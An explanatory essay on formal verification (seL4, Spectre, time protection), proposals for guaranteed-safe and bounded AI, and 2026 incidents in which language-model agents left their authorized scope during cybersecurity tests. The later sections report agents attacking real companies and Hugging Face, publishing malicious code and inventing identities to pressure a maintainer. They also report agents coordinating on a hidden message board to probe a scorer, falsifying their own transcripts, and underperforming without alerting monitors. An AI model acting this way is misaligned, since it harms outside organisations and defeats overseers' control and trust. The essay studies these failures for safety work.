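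Spectre, an attack made public in 2018, exploits the way modern processors save time by guessing which instructions a program will need next and starting on them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, and according to its official description, the program continues as if the extra work had never happened. But the work can leave traces in the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Another program can detect those traces by timing its own memory accesses, and if the discarded instructions handled a secret, the timing can reveal part of it. Trustworthy Systems' *Time Protection*, a project page from the Sydney group that works on seL4, notes that Spectre can make even supposedly trustworthy code leak secrets this way.

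*Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) explains that these features lie below the traditional interface between hardware and software, which has never specified how fast anything happens. A processor could therefore fully meet its specification and still leak information.

| | Rowhammer | Spectre |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Memory changes only when a program writes to it | Discarded work has no effect that another program can observe |
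| Real hardware | Frequent access to one row can change bits in another | Discarded work changes the cache and therefore the timing of later accesses |
| seL4 assumption that fails | The hardware behaves as the model predicts | The model includes every relevant information channel |
| Properties no longer assured | Potentially all of them | Confidentiality |

### Whether the theorem failed

A defender of the proofs can say that the theorem is still true. It states that the kernel keeps programs apart if the assumptions hold, and neither discovery revealed a mistake in the reasoning. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019), by Gernot Heiser, Gerwin Klein and Toby Murray, says that the seL4 verification does not model time and so cannot prove anything about timing channels.

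The defence is correct, but it doesn't help someone whose encryption key has leaked. People use a verified kernel because they want isolation on their own computer, and the theorem doesn't guarantee it if that computer violates the assumptions.

The proof made the failures easier to locate. After Spectre, nobody had to search thousands of lines of kernel code for the mistake that let one program learn another's secrets, because the proof's stated assumptions already excluded timing. Lampson had described this kind of channel 45 years earlier, using the example of a program that varies its use of the computer. Spectre used the processor's guesses as a new way to put a secret into such a channel. A warning about the whole class therefore remained accurate when a list of known attacks would have been out of date.

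### Adding time to the model

*Time Protection* (2018), by Qian Ge and colleagues, proposed that operating systems prevent leaks through timing, as they already prevent programs from reading each other's memory. Suppose a Trojan program has access to a secret and tries to send it to a spy program on the same processor. The kernel can give each program its own part of the larger caches, so that neither affects the other's part. The smallest caches and the records of past guesses are too small to divide, so the kernel has to reset them whenever it switches from the Trojan to the spy.

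Resetting creates its own channel. If the reset takes between 20 and 50 microseconds, depending on what the Trojan has done, the spy can learn something from its own start time. The kernel must therefore always wait until a fixed time, say 60 microseconds after the switch began, before starting the spy.

A proof based on this design only has to show that the Trojan cannot influence any stored state that affects the spy's timing. It doesn't have to predict how long anything takes. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023), by Scott Buckley, Rob Sison and colleagues, uses this idea to link time protection to seL4's existing proofs about storage. In the terms used for the bakery, the paper moves cache state from the omitted variables to the listed ones.

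The method depends on hardware support. Ge found that the Intel-type and Arm processors she tested had no instruction for resetting many of their internal components, and some of these components couldn't be switched off either, so no kernel could close every timing channel on those machines. Engineers at ETH Zurich have since given an open processor design an instruction that resets all this state and then waits until a fixed time. Sison reports that the design also has a large cache that the kernel can divide flexibly and reset in parts. The kernel can therefore close channels on this processor that it has to leave open on others, even with identical programs. This is good evidence that the boundary depends on the environment, although the kernel still has to use the new features correctly.

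### The state of the work in 2026

The project stopped when its Australian funding ran out, and Trustworthy Systems announced in January 2025 that it was restarting with money from Germany's Cyberagentur. Sison reported in *Where are we with Time Protection?* (September 2026) that his group had a formal definition of time protection and was still proving that the abstract model of seL4 satisfies it. The group had not yet completed the proof for the C code. For now the work covers only total isolation, where programs don't communicate at all.

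Progress has been slow partly because the existing proofs depend on one another. The group first planned to record every memory address that the kernel touched. But updating this record introduced changes at steps where many older proofs assumed that nothing changed, and more than 685 breakages remained after the group had repaired some. The new approach is to fix the permitted addresses in advance and show that the kernel never holds a reference to anything outside them. According to the abstract of the seL4 Summit talk (2026), this removed the main cause of the breakages.

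One-way communication is harder to enforce than total isolation. Suppose program A may send data to program B, but B must not send anything back. A writes to shared memory, and B only reads it. But reading changes the cache, and A can detect the change by timing its own accesses, so B can send a message just by reading. The kernel can prevent this by copying the data into separate memory for B, but Sison reports that copying adds about 19 to 34% to the time for each page of memory. His group is now developing a faster version for the new processor.

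Even the completed proof will assume that the hardware does what the new contract requires. A company called PlanV is due to verify the reset instruction's implementation. This would replace one assumption about the processor with a more detailed one, that the manufactured chip matches its verified design.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose similar assurances for AI systems in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They think tests alone can't justify enough confidence in a dangerous system. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release.

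Their proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The bakery designer's specification is closer to the world model than to this safety specification. A verifier then proves that the system satisfies the safety specification according to the world model, or at least gives an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The AI system can remain a black box.

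Dalrymple and colleagues include a world model because a verifier without one can check only the relation between a system's inputs and its outputs. That check would be enough for the permitted-output reading but not for the causal one.

The obvious objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen. It can describe a set of possibilities, W, that is deliberately too large. The verifier accepts a candidate x only if

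safe(x, w) holds for every w in W.

If the real world is in W, any candidate the verifier accepts is safe, no matter how it was found or how powerful the optimizer was.

Suppose tomorrow's dough spoils above 35 °C and the cupboard starts at 24 °C. The designer estimates that an oven setting will add 6 °C. A conservative model allows for 0 to 9 °C, plus up to 1.5 °C from unknown sources. The cupboard then reaches 34.5 °C at most, so the verifier accepts the setting. The extra allowance covers a new refrigerator motor or a sunny wall that nobody thought of, as long as its influence is small and acts through temperature, but it doesn't cover a leaking pipe. If the designer raises the allowance to 5 °C to be safer, the maximum becomes 38 °C and the verifier rejects the setting.

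A conservative model of memory could have worked in the same way. If it had allowed one bit in each word of memory to change at any time, for any reason, a system verified against it would have tolerated a single Rowhammer error in a word before anyone had discovered such errors. Several errors in the same word would still have defeated it. A model that let any number of bits change would cover every case, but no useful software could be verified against it. Jakobi had a similar difficulty when simulations varied so much that no reliable controller evolved.

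People are especially difficult to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of actions each person might take and requiring the system to be safe whichever of them occurs. This seems promising for a robot that must not hit anyone, since people can only move so fast. It is much harder for a chatbot, because almost any advice could lead to harm if the model allows every possible reaction.

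They give two other answers to the objection. One is that an AI system dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans must be operating in a world predictable enough to model. But an attacker needs to predict only one route that works, while the verifier's model has to cover all of them. People might also be unable to audit the system's own predictions. The other answer is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The history of seL4 supports this, but explicit assumptions can still be false.

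A probabilistic guarantee allows for some error in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a policy is safe for n steps according to the model, it is safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at one in a million, this is 99.9% over 1,000 steps but only 37% over a million. The value of ε must also hold for the policy the system chooses. Suppose one plan in 1,000 exploits an error in the model, and such plans look better than all the others. A system that compares 10,000 randomly generated plans will almost certainly find at least one and prefer it. An error rate estimated from typical plans would then be far too low, much as one estimated from ordinary programs would be too low for a Rowhammer attack.

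### Bounded AI

*Bounded AI might be viable*, a 2025 post by Mateusz on the forum LessWrong, proposes AI systems that can have large effects, but only within a chosen domain and subject to constraints there. Mateusz counts Guaranteed Safe AI as a related approach. Each system would have a description of how large its effects can be and how easily people can interrupt them, both inside and outside the domain. A system counts as bounded if this description is enough to conclude that deploying it won't cause unacceptable damage.

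The definition concerns effects, but the post relies heavily on limiting capabilities. In one example, a laboratory assistant searches for drugs and tests them on cells. It must understand chemistry and experimental methods but should be poor at modelling human psychology and unable to copy itself to other computers. A trustworthy person or a non-AI program checks every experiment before the assistant runs it. Mateusz recognizes that these limits must apply to the whole system, because a model may become more capable when developers connect it to tools.

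A commenter doubted that developers could produce excellent reasoning in a narrow domain without also producing general reasoning. As evidence that they could, Mateusz cited the very uneven abilities of early 2025 language models, though the post leaves open how long that unevenness would last. The commenter also objected that other developers would build unbounded systems anyway. Mateusz answered that their willingness to take the risk depends partly on what safer AI is already available. That may be true, and it gives some reason to hope that developers will choose bounded systems, but it doesn't make those systems any easier to bound.

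Limiting capabilities, for example by forbidding knowledge of psychology or computer engineering, would make deliberate attempts to escape less likely to succeed, but it wouldn't prevent effects that require no such knowledge. The evolved tic-tac-toe player crashed its opponents without knowing anything about computers, and a program can cause memory errors without representing electric charge. The post partly addresses this by requiring that the domain be well understood and that effects have no easy way out of it. For this reason it excludes automating AI safety research as a whole, but not subtasks that people can check.

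Where the limits are uncertain, Mateusz adds interruption as another protection. This assumes that people will notice harmful effects before they become unacceptable and will still be able to stop them. That is reasonable for a surgical robot that displays each movement before making it, but much less so for information leaks, which, as Lampson pointed out, usually leave no sign.

### Guarantees that remain possible

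A guarantee can be conditional and still honest, as seL4's is. An engineer can promise that the kernel isolates programs on any processor that meets a written contract. The promise is useful if someone can check whether a processor meets the contract, and a buyer can refuse one that doesn't. An AI developer could make a similar promise about a system that runs only on specified hardware, with specified tools and connections. If users' reactions affect safety, the conditions would have to cover the users too.

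A guarantee can also cover only a stated class of channels. The proof of time protection, if the group completes it, will cover timing differences caused by the processor's internal state, but not radio emissions or the heat that a computer gives off. Lampson's proposal to limit the rate of leakage is another option. If a covert channel carries at most one bit per hour, a 128-bit key takes more than five days to leak, so changing the key every day would limit the leak to at most 24 bits of each key.

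Probabilistic guarantees work best against failures that the system can't influence, such as cosmic rays. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Engineers achieved this without a complete model of the world, but the loads on a bridge aren't selected to exploit what the model omits. When an optimizer searches for such omissions, a probability is reliable only if it holds for the worst candidate the optimizer could find.

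None of these is a guarantee by design in the strict sense, because the system's construction alone doesn't establish that the conditions hold. Someone has to examine the surroundings, which can change after deployment. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend that people be able to audit the world model or monitor it while the system is running, since its assumptions may hold only part of the time.

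## Language-model agents told to stay in scope

People can tell a language-model agent where its task ends, which they could not do with an evolved circuit or a tree search. The agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a browser or a command line, over many steps. Its authorized scope is the systems and actions that the people in charge permit. They usually state it in the prompt, the written instructions the agent receives. The agent can compare a planned action with the prompt, and its written reasoning often shows it doing so. Researchers use this reasoning to infer what an agent believed, although it isn't a complete record of why the agent acted.

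A stated scope protects outsiders only if the prompt describes the boundary correctly, the agent recognizes when an action would cross it, and the agent then holds back. Failures of each kind occurred in 2026, mostly in cybersecurity tests where an agent must break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Restraint is hard to judge in these tests because the task is itself an attack. Testers also often switch off the classifiers that block dangerous behaviour, to measure everything the model can do.

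### Seven models on the same test networks

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran seven models on two simulated networks. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
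|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Runs are a better measure than actions here, because most of the actions came from one Mythos 5 agent's sustained attempt to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

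Mythos 5 left its scope in 21% of its runs and Sol in 3%. A difference this extreme would arise by chance only about 2% of the time if the runs were independent, but they were not. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. OpenAI (2026) explains that Sol, in its one unsanctioned run, used an access credential that another lab's agent had left in public. Early runs therefore changed the environment of later ones, and some of the later runs that left scope might have stayed within it if the first had.

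The other five models never left their scope, but this doesn't show that they were more restrained than Sol. Even if their true rate of unsanctioned actions were the same as Sol's, there would be about a 28% chance of seeing none in 44 runs. They may also have been less capable of taking such actions.

The prompt listed the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that they could not, but neither list included the public internet. AISI intended the boundary to be the edge of the simulated network. It did not tell the agents how they could use the internet or forbid them to deceive people. AISI says it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. The testers were therefore relying on the models' trained dispositions where the prompt gave no instructions.

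Other parts of the prompt encouraged agents to persist. A reader's comment on Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) quotes an instruction not to give up if the first approach failed and to try different methods. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI called the attacks "unprompted". That is accurate in that nobody asked for them, but AISI also lists the agents' persistence among the causes.

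Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* reports that in several runs, a configuration error marked the intended entry point as out of scope, so an agent that obeyed the prompt exactly could not complete the task. The error doesn't explain every case, because some agents left their scope even with correct instructions. But the error weakens the comparison between models, since AISI's summary doesn't break down the faulty prompts by model, and Mythos 5 may have received more than its share.

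### Real companies mistaken for part of an exercise

AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose, whereas Anthropic's had it by mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on 141,006 test runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems, and three organizations were affected in all. The tests used environments from an outside company, Irregular. The prompt told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access and set no limits on where they could look for the flag. But the environments were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

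| Model | Runs | What the model concluded | What it then did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | The target was real, although in two runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise | Continued the attack in all four |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | It might be on the real internet, but was probably in a simulation | Published malicious code, which ran on 15 real systems |
| An internal research model | 1 | The target was simulated, until it saw that the system it had entered had no connection with the exercise | Stopped |

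Mythos 5 at first reasoned correctly that publishing the code would be unacceptable if the internet were real. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because it took the systems' date of 2026 as proof that someone had staged the environment. But a model's training data ends before anyone uses the model, so the date on any real computer may look too late to it. By that test, the model could dismiss almost every real system as a simulation.

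The mistake is partly excusable because designers of cybersecurity tests often include realistic details. An agent that has met many convincing simulations has less reason to treat realism as evidence that a target is real. Suppose it has met 1,000 simulated targets for every real one, and now finds evidence that is 20 times as likely on a real system. The odds still favour a simulation by 50 to 1. But if attacking a real company is 100 times as bad as failing an exercise, a 1 in 51 chance of doing so is reason enough to stop. To stay in scope, the agent therefore has to give enough weight to the harm of being wrong, as well as estimate accurately whether the target is real.

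Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. That seems fair for the models' first contact with real systems, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued in all four runs after recognizing that its target was real. Anthropic also thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. AISI's results give some reason to doubt this, since its prompt listed systems inside and outside the scope, and Mythos 5 still went outside it.

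Irregular's environment caused the same trouble for models from two companies. In one of Anthropic's tests, the fictional target shared its name with a real website, and Opus 4.7 attacked the website. OpenAI reports a similar coincidence in a test at Irregular, where its model attacked a real site that it mistook for part of the simulation. Both models had been falsely told that they were offline. The fact that two developers' models made the same mistake is good evidence that the faulty environment mattered, but it doesn't show how often either model would have stopped after learning the truth.

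The newest of the three Claude models was the only one to stop, but by then it had scanned about 9,000 targets and broken into one of them. This only weakly suggests that later models respect scope better. Anthropic warns that the incidents were not a controlled comparison. The models worked on different tasks and saw different evidence that their targets were real, and two of the three appear in only one run each.

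### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents in these incidents had an incomplete or false description of their scope. OpenAI's agents had a clear instruction and still went further out of scope than the others. In July 2026 the company started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a flag. In the prompt, OpenAI told each agent to use only that flaw and warned that any other approach would fail the task. OpenAI had also intended to keep the agents off the internet and separate from one another. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main model was a research prototype that the company did not plan to release.

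METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened next. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had used a shared software-installation service as a message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on the prototype and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

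The share of agents that broke their instructions depends on which agents we count. The 700 that did so were at most a few per cent of the agents OpenAI launched, but most of the others apparently never used the message board. Among agents that used the board, the share was 58%. Of the 533 that had been on it for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined. These 533 had the clearest opportunity, but they aren't a fair sample of the model's behaviour either, because agents that objected to the board's other projects, most of which aimed at cheating on the test, may already have left.

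Some agents refused. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that called the activity "clearly unethical" and another that declined because it was unrelated to the task. A third hesitated because its instructions did not cover Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The hesitant agent understood that it needed permission and took this as authorization, although the other agent had no right to give it.

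The difficulty of the task made a large difference. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

The benchmark's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs may be impossible to exploit in the specified way, because it isn't always clear in advance whether a flaw is usable. An agent can stop once it finishes its task, but if the task is impossible, it can only give up or look elsewhere, and OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up. The figure of 47 therefore reflects both a stronger motive to leave the scope and more time to do so.

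METR's account is the most detailed available, but three researchers had to produce it in six days at OpenAI. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were so long that the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, even though agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. METR found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR also found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. Those falsifications were small tests, but the researchers could not rule out others they had missed.

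### A rule that became part of the puzzle

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and 89 showed an interest in finding a solution or other agents' attempts at one. Only 21 mentioned helping other agents or the group. An AI system assigned these labels, and METR had little time to check them.

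The agents were interested in the scorer because many of them had already found the flag by cheating. They had read the benchmark's published description and believed the scorer would examine their transcripts and reject a flag found that way. OpenAI's version of the test did not check transcripts. The agents could have passed by submitting the flag, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

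Unlike Layzell's circuits, which used radio waves because doing so raised their scores, these agents attacked a company because of a false belief about how testers would score them. Tracing every causal path to the actual score would have revealed no incentive for the attack. For an optimizer that plans, a safety analysis also has to cover what the optimizer might believe about its score.

OpenAI did find an incentive in earlier training. During one training run that contributed to the prototype, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and scoring code and tested the limits of their tools, and the training reinforced this behaviour. The company thinks this reinforcement may have made similar behaviour more likely in the July tests. A reward in training could therefore have shaped what the model tried in the tests, where that reward was absent.

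The wording of the rule may also have contributed. The prompt presented the boundary as a condition for passing, and many agents responded by looking for a way to appear to have met it. They might have responded differently if the prompt had explained that other systems belonged to people who had not agreed to the test. No one has reported a comparison of the two wordings, so this is a guess.

Trying to pass doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some took part in experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help other agents. Many of these volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the flag. One of them still had a very large computing budget left, but agreed to end its run after other agents urged it to. OpenAI believes the agents learned to share work with one another in training and carried this habit into settings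 where they were supposed to work alone.

The history of the message board supports that explanation. Agents first used the shared service to exchange notes in May, during training. OpenAI erased the notes as a side effect of rebuilding the service in early July. By 8 July, new agents with no access to the old messages had started another board. They could do so partly because the service still let them leave text for one another, but METR found that they also communicated in several other ways. These agents looked for ways around a barrier, which Layzell's algorithm would not have done.

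People had a chance to intervene. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and that staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board but decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

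### Changing the surroundings of one model

All these incidents mix differences between models with differences between settings. OpenAI later came closer to separating them with an evaluation of how readily a model attacks the infrastructure around it while working on ExploitGym. When OpenAI ran the evaluation with the system prompt and surrounding software of its public ChatGPT product, the rate of attacks could fall by a factor of more than 100.

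This is the best evidence from 2026 that whether a model stays in scope depends on its surroundings, because the reduction did not require retraining the model. But OpenAI was assessing its own product, and "can drop" may describe the largest reduction rather than a typical one. The company also changed the prompt and the software together, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from reminding the model of its limits and how much from software that left it fewer ways to act.

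The result also makes it harder to say what counts as the optimizer. A system prompt is outside the model's trained parameters, but it is part of the product that customers use. Someone assessing ChatGPT as a whole would call the lower rate a property of the system, while someone assessing the model alone would say that the system prompt and software were controlling the model. A developer can truthfully claim that the product respects its scope, but that claim doesn't apply when a tester runs the same model without the product's prompt and software.

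In experiments by Irregular, agents left their scope while working on ordinary assignments rather than cybersecurity tasks, with no instructions to attack anything. Their prompts contained common phrases, such as a request to be creative or a statement that the task was urgent. When the agents met obstacles such as an "access denied" message, they decided on their own to try to break through. The experiments establish that this can happen in ordinary work, but not how often it does.

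An "access denied" message is one way of presenting a boundary. An employee usually takes it to mean that someone has decided not to give them access, but an agent that has learned to fix errors until a program runs can take it as one more error. If the message named the owner of the files and explained how to ask for permission, the agent would be less likely to interpret it that way, though it would still need to wait for an answer.

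Agents also don't always wait for approval. GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released after Sol, sometimes asked for permission during outside tests and continued without receiving it, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. A clearer description of the boundary would probably not have helped in those runs, because an agent that asks has evidently recognized that the action may need approval.

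### Training for scope, and two tests that disagree

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began to train models more directly to stay in scope. Some of its automatic graders now assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. They reward an agent for reporting that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Other training environments teach agents to distrust instructions from unauthorized sources, and to keep to their original permissions during long tasks even if they find exposed passwords or other agents try to persuade them not to.

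This approach requires graders to recognize the unwanted behaviour, unlike training that withholds credit from a channel, as MONA does. Graders also need to know which tasks are broken, which ExploitGym's designers could only estimate roughly. If a grader rewards every report that a task is impossible, agents will learn to abandon hard tasks they could have solved. But rewarding only confirmed cases gives no credit to an agent that correctly stops on a task nobody has yet shown to be impossible.

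OpenAI reports that the training worked. According to its system card for Astra, a document on the model's abilities and risks, Astra is better than Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope. The company used several new tests, including a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. In browsing and office work, OpenAI also found Astra much less likely than Sol to make unauthorized transactions or get around controls.

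One of the tests imitated the July incident. It gave a model a difficult or impossible task and measured whether the model went beyond its assigned scope. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results of 48.2% for Sol without production safeguards and 0.0% for Astra.

Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that in AISI's tests, Astra took out-of-scope actions in a minority of cases, even when the task stated its scope explicitly. Some of these were simulated supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on. Socket reports that in outside tests Astra also created fake identities, as Mythos 5 had done in July.

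Differences in ability complicate comparisons between models. If testers count only completed attacks, the rate is

c = a × s,

where a is the share of runs in which the agent attempts the attack and s is the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose two models both attempt it in 30% of runs. If one succeeds in 80% of its attempts and the other in 20%, their rates will be 24% and 6%, with no difference in restraint. Astra is much better at cybersecurity than Sol, so a count of completed attacks could make it look less restrained than it is. But ability can't explain why Astra left its scope in some of AISI's tests and never in OpenAI's.

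One possible reason is that the tests differ in how closely they resemble Astra's training. OpenAI designed its test after the Hugging Face incident, while it was training models to avoid the same failures. A model could learn to stop when a task looks impossible without learning to leave outsiders alone when attacking them would help it finish. The July incident involved the first kind of situation, while AISI's simulation seems to have involved the second. The tests may also have used different versions of Astra. The zero is comparable to Sol's 48.2% only if Astra also ran without production safeguards.

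Astra might also have recognized OpenAI's test as a test. Futurum Group notes that, under adversarial testing, Astra could deliberately do worse on an evaluation without alerting monitors built to catch this. It also wrote shorter reasoning than Sol, which gave monitors less to examine. These findings don't prove that Astra behaved well because it recognized the test, but they make its score of zero less reassuring.

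### A trait of the model, or a response to the prompt

If respect for scope were a stable trait, one model would be more restrained than another in most settings, even if both behaved worse in difficult ones. Mythos 5 provides some evidence for this, since it tried to spread malicious code through public software both in AISI's tests, where it was deliberately given internet access, and in Anthropic's, where it was told it had none. But investigators noticed these two incidents because something had gone wrong, so the incidents can't show how the model usually behaves.

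The results for Sol and Astra vary much more from test to test. Sol left its scope in 3% of its runs on AISI's test networks but in 48% of cases in OpenAI's imitation of the July incident. Astra never did so in OpenAI's test but sometimes did in AISI's. Astra may still be more restrained than Sol in most settings, but neither model has a single rate that holds everywhere. Their developer also found a more than hundredfold difference between settings, while AISI's July figures for Mythos 5 and Sol differ by a factor of about seven. Those ratios come from different tests, so they can be compared only roughly. Even so, the identity of the model alone was a poor predictor of its behaviour.

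The surroundings don't determine everything either. Some agents on OpenAI's message board refused to join an attack that most of the others joined, although nearly all of them ran on the same model and had similar instructions. Small differences in what each agent had read or written earlier may explain the refusals. A single rate for a model in a given setting can therefore hide large differences in behaviour between runs.

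A more informative experiment would vary the model and the presentation of the boundary separately. It could give two models the same tasks, half of them solvable and half impossible. In some runs the prompt would name the public internet as out of scope, and in others it would omit this restriction. Some runs would also contain clear evidence that a target belonged to an uninvolved company. Two models and two versions of each of these three conditions would make 16 combinations. Reliably detecting a difference as large as that between 3% and 21% would take about 50 runs per combination, or 800 in total. That is more than six times as many as AISI ran in July, but less than 1% of the 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed.

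The experimenters would have to count attempts as well as completed attacks, and start each run with a clean copy of the environment so that no agent could find what another had left. They would also have to simulate the internet, since a test on the real one could harm people who had not agreed to take part. An agent that detected the simulation might behave better than it would elsewhere, or might conclude, as Mythos 5 did, that nothing it attacked was real.
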